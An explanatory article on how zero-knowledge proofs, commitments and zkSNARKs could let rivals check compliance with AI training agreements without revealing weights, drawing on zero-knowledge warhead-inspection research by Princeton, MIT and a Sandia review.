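# Zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation for checking compliance with AI agreements

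## Proofs that convince without revealing

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the checker, that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond its truth. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and some digital currencies now use them to confirm that a hidden payment is valid. Researchers have recently begun to ask whether they could also help states or companies check one another's compliance with agreements to limit AI. No AI agreement now in force requires them.

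Suppose that two rivals agree to limit the training of AI models. Training is the long computation that repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to fit a body of data. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine what output the model gives for an input. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. A limit on training would most naturally cap how many FLOPs, or floating-point operations, a developer may use. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication.

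Each side now has to check the other, but direct inspection would expose too much. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the code and training data contain much of the know-how that produced it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) attributes the reluctance to allow inspection to states' fear that a rival will find weaknesses to exploit in their industrial or military systems, and to companies' fear that a competitor will learn the insights behind their lead.

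One proposal is to use a machine instead of a human inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI systems that would work through sensitive data and output only a harmless final result. It puts them one to four years away and notes that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy. Harack points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can read every byte of a piece of code and satisfy themselves that it keeps nothing. This is a good argument for short programs, but it applies poorly to an AI inspector. Its judgement depends on billions of weights that nobody can read in this way, and nobody can yet show that it would judge faithfully.

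Checking a proof requires no judgment. The inspected side does the hard work of producing the proof, and the other side runs a small program that performs a fixed calculation and accepts or rejects it.

### What a proof has to achieve

An ordinary mathematical proof is a text that anyone can check line by line. Whoever checks it learns why the statement is true and can convince others by copying it out, so this kind of proof does not work when the reason must stay secret. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) loosened the definition of a proof in two ways. The proof becomes a conversation in which the checker asks questions that depend on private coin tosses, and the definition allows a tiny chance that the checker accepts a false statement.

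Such a conversation is a proof if it is complete and sound. Completeness means that the checker almost certainly accepts a true statement when both parties follow the rules. Soundness means that the checker almost certainly rejects a false statement, whatever the prover does. Formally, for every constant k, once the statement x is long enough, the checker must accept with probability at least 1 − |x|⁻ᵏ if x is true and at most |x|⁻ᵏ if x is false, where |x| is the length of x in bits. The exact thresholds matter little, because repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict pushes the two probabilities as close to 1 and 0 as needed. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) therefore starts from 2/3 and 1/3.

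Soundness covers every possible prover, including one that ignores the protocol, so the checker need not trust the prover or know what program it runs. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that the checker need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. They also wanted a proof that could replace a trusted outsider, because many security procedures would work if such an outsider could vouch at the right moment that one party is telling the truth. Rivals who cannot agree on a neutral inspector have a similar need.

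The third condition, zero knowledge, protects the prover. It is easier to grasp with an example on the table.

### Twenty rounds with a secret square root

The example comes from the same paper, with small numbers. All arithmetic is "mod 77", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The prover claims that 23 is a square, meaning that some number multiplied by itself leaves 23. The secret is 10, since 10² = 100, which leaves 23. Anyone could find this root by trial and error. In real use, the modulus has hundreds of digits, and for suitably chosen numbers nobody knows a fast way even to tell squares from non-squares without knowing the modulus's prime factors.

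To begin a round, the prover picks a fresh random number, say 15, and sends only its square, 71. The checker then tosses a coin.

| Coin | The prover sends | The checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | the random number, 15 | 15² leaves 71 |
| Tails | the random number times the secret, 15 × 10, which leaves 73 | 73² leaves 16, and so does 71 × 23 |

An honest prover can answer either way, but a cheat who falsely claims that 6 is a square mod 77 can answer at most one side of the coin for any opening number. If the cheat could answer both, dividing the tails answer by the heads answer would give a square root of 6, which doesn't exist mod 77. The cheat can still gamble on tails by choosing the answer 5 first and working backwards to the opening number 17, because 17 × 6 and 5² both leave a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. But if the coin lands heads, the cheat needs a square root of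 17, which doesn't exist mod 77 either.

A cheat therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2. The chance of passing every round is at most 1/4 after two rounds, about one in a thousand after ten, and one in 1,048,576 after twenty. A checker who wants more certainty can ask for forty rounds, which lowers the chance to at most about one in a trillion.

The prover needs a fresh random number in each round to keep the secret hidden. If the prover reused 15 and the coin fell differently the second time, the checker would have both 15 and 73 and could divide one by the other to recover the secret, 10. According to Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, the intuition for the whole subject is that an answer is useful only as evidence that the prover could also have answered the question the checker did not ask.

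### Why the checker learns nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues define a proof as zero-knowledge if the checker could have produced the record of the whole conversation without the prover, using only the fact that the statement is true. The program that produces this record is called the simulator. This definition is much stricter than requiring that the checker see only random-looking numbers, since such numbers can carry a good deal of information.

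For the square-root proof, the simulator uses the same trick as the cheat. It first settles on tails, then picks the answer 30 and works backwards to the opening number 9. The record "9, tails, 30" passes every test, since 30² and 9 × 23 both leave a remainder of 53, and the simulator made it without using the number 10. Records made this way have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the checker can learn nothing from a real conversation that it couldn't have learned from its own forgeries.

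The proof is still sound even though anyone can forge a record of it. The checker is convinced because they tossed the coin after the opening number arrived, so a live prover could not choose the coin first, as a simulator can. The record alone does not convince a third party who reads it afterwards.

It is harder to show that a proof reveals nothing to a dishonest checker, who chooses heads or tails by some scheme in the hope of tricking the prover. The simulator does this by guessing which side the scheme will produce and restarting the round when the guess is wrong, which takes two attempts on average. Some sensible-looking protocols do reveal information to a dishonest checker. For example, a prover can show that a number is *not* a square by sorting numbers that the checker has made up into squares and non-squares, which would be impossible if the claim were false. An honest checker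 learns nothing, because it made the numbers and already knows which are which. But a dishonest one could slip in another number, such as 42, and learn which kind it is. Goldwasser and colleagues fixed the protocol by making the checker first prove, also without revealing anything, that it had made its numbers by the rules. It matters that the definition of zero knowledge covers dishonest checkers, because inspectors who depart from the agreed procedure are a standing worry in arms control.

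The definition of zero knowledge also covers a checker who already has relevant information. The
simulator and the checker both receive this information as an extra input, and the simulator's forgeries must still be indistinguishable from real proofs. A state's checker would have whatever its intelligence services had gathered, and the proof must not reveal more when combined with that information.

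Zero knowledge has three grades, which differ in how closely simulated records must match real ones. In the perfect grade, which the square-root proof attains, the two kinds are identical, so a judge given a record can only guess whether it is real. In the statistical grade they may differ, but so slightly that no amount of study would help the judge. In the computational grade they may differ more, but no judge with realistic computing time could tell them apart.

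Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals the statement it proves. If a developer proves to a rival that its training run used between 4.0 and 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the proof leaks nothing else, but the rival now has a fairly exact figure.

### Committing to hidden data

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, showed that every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof, given secure encryption. NP contains the statements for which evidence exists that a program can check quickly. One that would be useful to an inspector is "There are weights that match this fingerprint and give this output on this input", where the weights are the evidence. Cryptographers call the evidence the witness; "secret input" is a plainer name.

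Their construction needs a commitment, the digital counterpart of a locked box. Vadhan explains the construction with physical boxes. The prover wants to show that the dots in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover knows such a colouring, swaps the three colours around at random, locks each dot's colour in its own box and hands over all the boxes. The checker picks one line and receives the keys to the boxes for the two dots it joins. The two boxes should contain different colours. Because of the random swap, the checker sees only a random pair of different colours, which it could have made up. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail this check, and the checker has some chance of picking it.

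The chance of catching a cheat in one round may be small. In a network with 1,000 lines, a cheat could survive a round 999 times in 1,000, and it takes about 13,800 rounds to cut the chance of surviving them all to one in a million, which the square-root proof did in twenty. Since any NP statement translates into a colouring problem, any NP statement can be proved in zero knowledge this way. The method is very impractical, though, and much of the later work in the field went into finding better ones.

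A commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about its contents, and binding, meaning that the committer cannot change the contents after handing it over. The usual digital tool is a hash function, a public procedure such as SHA-3 that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more files than hashes, but finding two is impractical, taking about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a good function with 256-bit outputs. So a developer that publishes the hash of its weights today cannot pass off other weights as the originals next year. If the committed data is easy to guess, such as a yes or a no, anyone can hash the guesses and compare the results with the published hash, so the committer adds a long random number to the data before hashing it.

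Checking any part of a file against a plain hash requires producing the whole file. Merkle trees remove this requirement. Thaler illustrates one with the sixteen letters of "acommittedstring". The committer hashes the letters in pairs to get eight hashes, then hashes those in pairs to get four, then two, then one. The last hash, called the root, is the commitment.

Suppose the checker asks for the twelfth letter, a "t". The committer sends the letter, its neighbour "s", and three hashes, which cover the neighbouring pair "ed", the last four letters "ring", and the first eight letters. With these the checker can recompute the four hashes on the path from that letter up to the root and compare the last one with the root it received at the start. To lie about the letter, the committer would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path.

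Each doubling of the data adds one step. A tree over a trillion weights has about 40 levels, so proving the value of one weight takes about 40 short strings, or a little over a kilobyte. The simple version also exposes the neighbouring item, here the letter "s", but hashing each item with its own random number first avoids this. A party can therefore commit to an enormous secret with 32 bytes and later reveal and prove any small piece of it on demand.

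### From a conversation to a single message

Interactive proofs are inconvenient between rivals because each checker has to hold its own conversation with the prover, and the record of that conversation convinces no one else. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the need for a conversation. The prover runs all the rounds in parallel, hashes the statement together with all the opening messages, and takes the coin tosses from the hash. Nobody can predict the hash before fixing the messages that go into it, so the prover cannot tailor the messages to the tosses. Anyone can check the resulting document at any time.

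Twenty rounds are no longer enough when a hash function replaces the live checker. A cheat facing a live checker can make only one attempt at a time, and the checker sees each failure. With a hash function, the cheat can privately try a million sets of opening messages, which might take a laptop a few seconds, and send only the one that works. In Thaler's comparison, a cheat facing a live checker at a strength of 60 bits has a one in 2⁶⁰ chance per attempt. A billion attempts at one per second would take over 30 years and would still almost certainly fail. For single-message proofs, the usual advice is at least 100 or 128 bits.

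The hash function also changes the kind of guarantee the checker has. Strictly speaking, a proof is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. With a hash function, a prover with enough power could find colliding files and so "prove" something false. Cryptographers call such a system an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Nearly all practical systems are arguments, but everyday usage drops the distinction. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) is typical in using "zero-knowledge proof" for both.

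A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short, and "non-interactive" means that the prover sends one message. "Of knowledge" means that the proof shows the prover has certain data, rather than only that the data exists. Balan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the hash function SHA-256, which must have collisions among 257-bit inputs because there are twice as many inputs as outputs. One can prove this without being able to name a single collision. Similarly, a file that matches a published hash may well exist whether or not the developer has it, and the checker wants to know that the developer has it.

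A computation of any length can be checked using a short message. The prover breaks the computation into additions and multiplications, writes down the result of each step, and encodes this record as a polynomial, an expression like 3x² + 2x + 1 with far more terms. The record is correct only if a second polynomial, built from the first, is zero everywhere. A polynomial of degree one million that is not zero everywhere can be zero at no more than a million points. So if the checker tests one point chosen at random from, say, 10³⁸, a false record passes with a probability of about 10⁻³². A commitment fixes the polynomial before the prover learns which point will be tested, and random masking terms keep the value at that point from revealing anything about the secret input.

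The resulting proofs can be as small as 192 bytes, according to SIGARCH's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, a post on the blog of a professional society for computer architects. But the same post reports that generating a zkSNARK takes the prover five to six orders of magnitude longer than running the original program, so one second of computing would take about 28 hours to twelve days to prove. This ratio of proving work to original work, called the overhead, is the main reason many attractive uses remain out of reach.

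Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI. In the scheme of *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider publishes a commitment to its model and then returns each output with a proof that the committed model produced it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists zkSNARKs among the methods for confidential audits of AI work. The individual components are more developed than complete systems. In mid-2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked proofs from raw data through training to a model's outputs, and of no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs.

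### Where trust remains

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checker's guarantee to one line: the output equals the program applied to the input. The parties to an agreement need other evidence for anything else they want to know. A scheme is trust-minimized if it still rests on only a few assumptions, and each side has a list of them and can check them for itself. The term is more modest than "trustless", which people in the field also use but which is rarely accurate. In AI agreements, the parties may still have to trust the measurements, the hardware, the specification and the proof system.

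A proof that depends on a fact about the physical world also depends on measurements. Allen and colleagues observe that a program can establish that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it rained. Likewise, a proof that a data centre's power readings add up to less than some limit is only as reliable as the meter, much as the inspection of a nuclear warhead depends on the detector.

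The hardware that takes the readings, protects the signing keys and runs the programs must also be secure. Confidential computing, in which a chip isolates a computation and signs a statement of which program it ran, is cheap and already on sale. Its makers designed it to resist hostile software. Allen and colleagues note that the newer server versions gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed, which is a problem when the inspected state has the machines in its own building. Harack thinks such chips are good enough to protect commercial secrets but would not rely on them against a determined great power.

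The specification is the exact statement that the proof establishes, and it may not cover everything the agreement was meant to achieve. Even a valid proof that one declared training run stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't rule out a second, undeclared run. Tests have a similar weakness. Harack warns that a developer who knows their content in advance can build a model that passes them while defeating their purpose.

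Finally, the proof system's mathematical assumptions must hold, and its software must be correct. Programmers have made mistakes in such software, including in the Fiat–Shamir step. Some zkSNARKs also depend on someone honestly generating random public values in a setup phase. Two rivals would have to run that phase jointly or choose a system that does not need it but has larger proofs.

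## Zero-knowledge inspection of nuclear warheads

The problem of inspecting secrets arose in nuclear arms control long before it arose in AI, and arms-control researchers have already built zero-knowledge inspection equipment and tried it on physical objects. In their terms, the prover is the host and the checker is the inspector. The host wants the dismantling of a warhead to count towards a treaty limit, so it has to convince the inspector that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead and not a dummy.

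Past treaties avoided the question of whether a warhead is real. New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian arsenals, capped deployed long-range weapons, and its inspectors could rely on missiles, submarines and bombers being large and easy to count. Counting launchers doesn't work for warheads in storage or for short-range weapons. If a treaty covered those too, a state could hand over dummies for dismantlement and keep the real weapons elsewhere.

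No nuclear state will let inspectors look inside its warheads, which would be the obvious way to check that they are authentic. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, give two reasons. Many people read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding the disclosure of warhead designs, and nuclear states fear that disclosure would weaken their deterrent. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), call it a paradox that inspectors must become highly confident that an item is authentic while learning nothing about it.

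A good inspection has to catch fakes that differ from a real warhead in either materials or shape. The host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a cheaper grade, or use the right amount of plutonium but in rough slabs instead of precisely made shells.

### Why information barriers did not settle the matter

Since the 1990s, most proposals for warhead inspection have used an information barrier, a machine placed between the inspector and the measurement. A detector records the warhead's radiation in full, electronics analyse the secret data, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

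The barrier can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the item's radiation with a template recorded from a reference warhead. A project by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency used the attribute approach between 1996 and 2002. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) notes a weakness in this approach, which is that the host knows exactly which fakes will pass once the thresholds are fixed. Templates are harder to fool, but the barrier must handle far more sensitive data to use them.

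With either method, both sides have to trust the machine. The host must be certain that it doesn't store or transmit the secret measurement, while the inspector must be certain that the green light comes from a real measurement and not from a hidden switch. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser reduce the dispute to who supplies the equipment and who has custody of it last before the inspection. Projects usually conclude that the host will supply the equipment. That satisfies the host, but the inspector then has to test the device in the host's building, perhaps with the host's tools, and can't examine it afterwards because it has handled secrets.

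Taking the device apart doesn't settle the question either. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a modern barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, which have much larger parts, but someone still has to authenticate the software they run.

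Philippe and colleagues think it may be easier to reverse the roles. The inspector would supply a single-use information barrier, and the host would run it, commit to the result, then keep the device and take it apart before releasing the result. This helps, but a rigged device's red and green lights could still reveal the answer to a question other than the agreed one. The Princeton group put most of its effort into avoiding the secret measurement altogether.

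### The preloaded detectors

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), a talk at Los Alamos, introduces the method with marbles. The host has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but won't say how many. If each cup holds 40, the host privately puts 60 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both buckets hold 100, a total the two sides agreed on beforehand, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but nothing about how many marbles they held.

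Now suppose the cups hold 40 and 45. If the host puts 60 in each bucket, one bucket ends at 105 and the host is caught. The host can pass only by putting 60 in one bucket and 55 in the other and hoping that the inspector pairs the 40 with the 60 and the 45 with the 55. The inspector chooses the pairing after the host has filled the buckets, so this works half the time.

In a warhead inspection, neutrons replace the marbles and bubble detectors replace the buckets. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets that are ready to boil. A fast neutron that strikes a droplet can turn it into a bubble, which stays in place so that anyone can count it later from a photograph. The tubes contain no electronics. Bubbles accumulate over several exposures, which makes preloading possible. *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser,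 Barak and Goldston, 2013) describes the following inspection.

1. The two sides pick one or more reference warheads at random from deployment sites. The host brings these and the items for inspection to a dismantlement facility in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a total, Nmax, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam. Take 1,000.
3. The inspector announces which way the containers should face and which detector positions she wants to use.
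4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles a real warhead would add at each position and secretly preloads the detectors with the remainder. Where the warhead would add 320, the preload is 680. Over the whole array, the preloads form a negative of the warhead's neutron image.
5. The host offers the detectors in pairs, wrapped so that nobody can read them. For each pair, the inspector chooses which detector goes with the reference warhead and which with the item.
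6. A generator fires neutrons through both objects, and the two sides count the bubbles.

If the item is genuine, every detector's final reading is near 1,000. The inspector could have written down such readings without seeing a warhead. This is the same test of zero knowledge that the simulator provides for the square-root proof. The host's secrets are protected only if the host is honest. If the item is a fake that doesn't match the preload, the readings are no longer flat and reveal something about the object or the real design. Glaser and colleagues regard this as a useful deterrent, since a host who cheats puts its own secrets at risk.

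### The odds of getting caught

A cheating host has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, provided that the measurement always exposes a wrong pairing. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth. The exact figure for five rounds is 31/32, or nearly 97%.

Testing many items together is more efficient. In an example from Philippe and colleagues, the host claims that 25 items match one reference warhead and prepares 26 negatives, which the inspector assigns at random. If one item is a fake, the host escapes detection only if the single fake negative is assigned to it, a 1 in 26 chance, so the inspector catches the fraud with 96% probability in a single pass. With two identical fakes, both fake negatives must be assigned to them, and the chance falls to 1 in 325. The host's odds improve again only when nearly everything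 is fake. If all 25 items are identical fakes, the one real negative must be assigned to the reference warhead, and the chance is again 1 in 26.

These odds get worse if the measurement is imperfect. Suppose ten objects go through together and a wrong pairing escapes notice one time in ten. A cheating host then has a 1/10 chance of getting a lucky assignment, plus a 9/10 × 1/10 chance of getting an unlucky one that nobody notices, so it passes 19% of the time. Another round with fresh preloads lowers this to under 4%.

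### Why the preloads must be noisy

Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that collects 1,000 bubbles on average will rarely collect exactly 1,000. Its counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. For an average of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 32, and most readings fall between 940 and 1,060.

This scatter could reveal the secret even if the average does not. If the host preloaded exactly 680 bubbles every time, all the randomness would come from the 320 bubbles added by the measurement, and the readings would scatter by about 18 instead of 32. An inspector with enough readings could infer the 320 from that scatter. The preload therefore has to be a Poisson count too, with an average of 680. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so the total scatters by 32 whatever the split between preload and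 measurement.

Noise also limits what the inspector can detect. At a reading of 1,000 bubbles, the random scatter is about 32, or 3.2%, so a single detector cannot reliably reveal a fake that raises the reading to 1,030. Combining many detectors can reveal it, and so can using a higher bubble count, because the scatter shrinks relative to the reading. At 5,000 bubbles it is about 71, or 1.4%.

The Princeton group first tested the method in simulation. They modelled the British Test Object, a non-nuclear practice object almost 19 centimetres across whose concentric rings include 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, then replaced the tungsten rings with lead ones of the same size. With a total of 1,000 and an alarm set so that 5% of genuine items would need a retest, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to bring the fake's chance of passing below 1%. For the 2014 paper, they raised the total to 5,000 and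 also simulated a much smaller change, removing 543 grams of tungsten (7% of the tungsten in the object) from one segment of the outer ring.

### Aluminium and steel cubes

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton reported building a small version in 2016. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. An inch of steel removes about 44% of the experiment's 14-MeV neutrons and an inch of aluminium about 27%, so the pattern casts a distinctive shadow. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind the cubes, about 110 centimetres from the neutron source.

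The team measured the reference pattern, preloaded the detectors with its negative, and then inspected five patterns. For each one, they added up ten exposures of about four minutes. The agreed total for a match was 1,191 bubbles per detector, and they calculated the probability that a matching object would deviate from it by chance at least as much as the inspected pattern did.

| Inspected pattern | Chance that a match would stray this far |
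|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching pattern gave flat readings, and the three larger changes were unmistakable. Detecting the smallest change depends on the false-alarm rate the inspector accepts. An inspector who accepts 5% would reject the object, but one who accepts only 1% would let it through, so a change this small needs more exposures.

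The experiment shows that preloading works with real detectors and real noise, but it covered much less than an inspection would. It used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The preloads always matched the reference pattern, so the experiment did not test the inspector's random choice.

### Telling isotopes apart

Fast neutrons reveal shape well but are poor at distinguishing isotopes, which are variants of an element with different numbers of neutrons. At 14 MeV, uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, and the much more common uranium-238 undergo fission at similar rates, so a host might substitute the cheaper uranium-238. Glaser and Goldston proposed adding a second source with much slower neutrons, at around 300 keV. They simulated its use on an 8-centimetre plutonium sphere to distinguish weapons-grade material (93.7% plutonium-239) from material with 81.2%.

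*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT, proposed using nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs X-rays at a few exact energies and re-emits them. Each isotope has its own set of energies. When a beam with a broad range of energies passes through a warhead, the isotopes inside remove some of the X-rays at their own energies. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts only the host knows. The foil absorbs X-rays that remain at those energies and re-emits them, and detectors shielded from the warhead measure this emission.

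The more plutonium the warhead contains, the weaker the glow from the foil's plutonium. But the glow also depends on the foil, so the inspector can't tell how much of the effect is due to the warhead. The same foil stays in place for the reference warhead and the item, so any difference between the two readings must come from the objects. Repeating the measurement at random angles makes it hard to pass off the right material in the wrong shape. In simulations that Danagoulian presented, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 changed the reading by 107 times its statistical uncertainty (107 sigma), and replacing it with fuel-grade plutonium changed it by 14.6 sigma. A change of more than five sigma is very unlikely to be chance.

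Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) reported the laboratory test in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They used stand-ins for warheads, made from plates of depleted uranium between slabs of plastic. For the fakes, they replaced the uranium with lead of almost the same mass per unit area, a swap that an ordinary X-ray image would probably not have revealed. The three fakes with no uranium differed from the genuine object by 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 sigma. A fourth, with only half the uranium replaced, differed by 4.6 sigma. When they measured the genuine object again on another day, it differed by 1.7 sigma, mostly because the beam had drifted. An alarm threshold of three sigma classifies all five measurements correctly. Each object took about an hour to measure.

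Real warheads are thicker and their key isotopes fluoresce more weakly, so the same equipment would need several orders of magnitude more time. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could examine a uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle and the hardest plutonium design they considered in about five hours.

The MIT method gives up some secrecy for this sensitivity. Vavrek and colleagues state that it is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the disguised readings, which depend on the warhead. They suggest that the host add plates of warhead material in unknown amounts, so that even a perfect analysis would give only an upper limit on what the warhead contains. Fichtlscherer and colleagues have since shown that someone can reconstruct a simple symmetrical object from enough measurements of this general kind. Their model leaves out the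 foil, but their result is a good reason to limit the number of measurements and to change the foil whenever the angle changes. The Princeton method has a stronger claim to secrecy, but there is better evidence that the MIT method would catch a change of isotope.

### What counts as a proof when the evidence is physical

The definitions of soundness and zero knowledge were written for messages, not for physical objects such as warheads. In 2014, Ben Fisch, Daniel Freund and Moni Naor made the first attempt to extend them formally to physical objects, in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*. As Philippe and colleagues describe it, they divide an inspection into a physical layer, which covers every operation on real objects, and a logical layer, which covers the rules about who chooses what and when. In the logical layer, they replace each physical operation with an idealised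 model. For example, a detector becomes a procedure that draws a reading from a known distribution. They can then prove theorems about the protocol in the ordinary way, and the theorems apply to the real inspection as long as the equipment behaves like the models.

Philippe and colleagues build on this with a definition for warheads. Let X be the secret details of an object that has the claimed property, and let Y be what the inspector observes. The inspection is perfectly zero-knowledge if Y has the same probability distribution for every such X. Because two warheads from one production line are never quite identical, Philippe and colleagues also adapt statistical zero-knowledge.

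The division is useful mainly because it forces designers to write down each assumption that mathematics cannot prove, such as that a tube of gel responds to neutrons as its maker claims. The two sides can then argue about these assumptions one at a time.

### Sandia's objections

Most criticism of the protocol has concerned its physical layer. In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, radiation detection and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, to work through the protocol in a tabletop exercise. They published their findings in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) and in a shorter review, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*.

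Their most serious objection is that a match proves only that the items are the same. If all the items match, they could all be real warheads or all be empty containers. Someone has to establish by other means that the reference item is a warhead, and the panel saw no way around this. The reference item also has to be present at every later inspection, so both sides must guard it for years in a way that satisfies the inspector.

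The Princeton group had always accepted that it needed a "golden warhead", one known to be real. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). The group proposed taking one from a deployed missile, reasoning that a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies. The Sandia panel replied that a host might install a dummy on a missile for just this purpose. Princeton University describes a better version, in which the items compared include several warheads that the inspector picks from deployed missiles. If at least one of those warheads is real and all the items match, all the items are real.

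Inspectors can guard against dummy warheads by picking missiles at random from those a state has deployed. If half of the deployed missiles secretly carried dummies, the chance that ten missiles picked at random all carried them would be about one in a thousand, and the state would have given up half its deterrent to get those odds. This method seems strong for large arsenals of identical warheads, but weaker for small arsenals or for types that are no longer deployed. Vavrek and colleagues leave the matter open, because a full solution requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile. AI agreements have a similar difficulty, since a proof that two sets of weights are identical doesn't show that either is the model the developer uses.

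The panel's next concern was that errors could reveal information about the warhead. The parties can rerun a digital proof after an honest mistake without harm, but in a warhead inspection, any result that isn't flat exposes part of the preload. A slightly misaligned container would reveal the outline of the warhead's internal edges, and if the neutron source failed to fire, the detectors would show the entire negative. Even errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many.

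Part of the remedy is to mix up the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector sees the spread of the counts but not where each one came from. Glaser and colleagues had suggested this in 2013, and the panel had a similar idea, though it wasn't sure that the spread alone would be harmless. The host could also look first and withhold any result that leaked information, but then it could withhold evidence of cheating too. Glaser and Goldston proposed a physical commitment to address this. Someone photographs the detectors blind and leaves the film undeveloped. The host then checks the detectors in private and releases them if it is satisfied that nothing has leaked. The inspector compares them with the developed film. The host can still refuse to release a result, but it can't alter one, and an inspector would be right to treat a refusal as suspicious.

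Inspectors will want to see the equipment reject a fake before they trust its acceptances. But a rejection exposes some of the preload, so the demonstration could leak secret information. The panel suggested that the inspector bring an object known to be fake, but left open how to share the result safely.

Radiation measurements are also too slow to repeat as often as a digital proof, which can issue its challenge thousands of times. Each measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, and the panel thought that many more than a few tens per object would be unrealistic. Testing items in large groups solves much of this problem but helps less with false alarms, which the square-root proof doesn't have. An honest host will sometimes fail by bad luck, so the two governments have to agree in advance on how many failures call for a retest and how many justify an accusation of cheating.

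Finally, the panel noted that an interactive proof convinces only the checker who took part, which may not be enough for a treaty. Two states that have agreed to disarm will often also want to convince their allies and the rest of the world, who may suspect the two states of colluding.

The panel thought that the inspector's last-minute choice was one of the most valuable parts of the scheme and would be useful with almost any detector. In ordinary inspections, the host controls the measurement to protect its secrets, so the inspector has little reason to believe the result. A choice that the host can't predict restores some of the inspector's confidence without giving the inspector any access to the data.

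### What both sides still have to trust

The protocol removes the need to trust a computer with secrets. What remains is mostly physical.

| What they rely on | What could go wrong | How they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron source | The wrong dose exposes the preload or makes honest items fail | Each side runs its own monitor during the measurement |
| Detectors | Altered sensitivity hides a mismatch | The inspector takes spare detectors home to test, and re-exposes some used ones |
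| Preloads | Older bubbles look different from fresh ones, or someone reads them early | The host tests for ageing in advance and keeps the tubes covered |
| Custody | Someone swaps an item between selection and measurement | Both sides use seals and watch the containers |
| Reference warhead | Everything matches a dummy | The inspector picks warheads from deployed missiles |

Most of these checks are simple enough for each side to carry out itself, which is an improvement on a chip that neither side can see inside. But they are not yet a working procedure. After the 2016 experiment, Princeton University (2016) listed as unresolved how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead, how to keep the preloads both secret and credible, and whether a state could safely fire neutrons at its actual warheads.

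### The state of the work in 2026

No treaty has used any of these methods. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state. New START expired in February 2026, and according to Fichtlscherer and colleagues, no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force.

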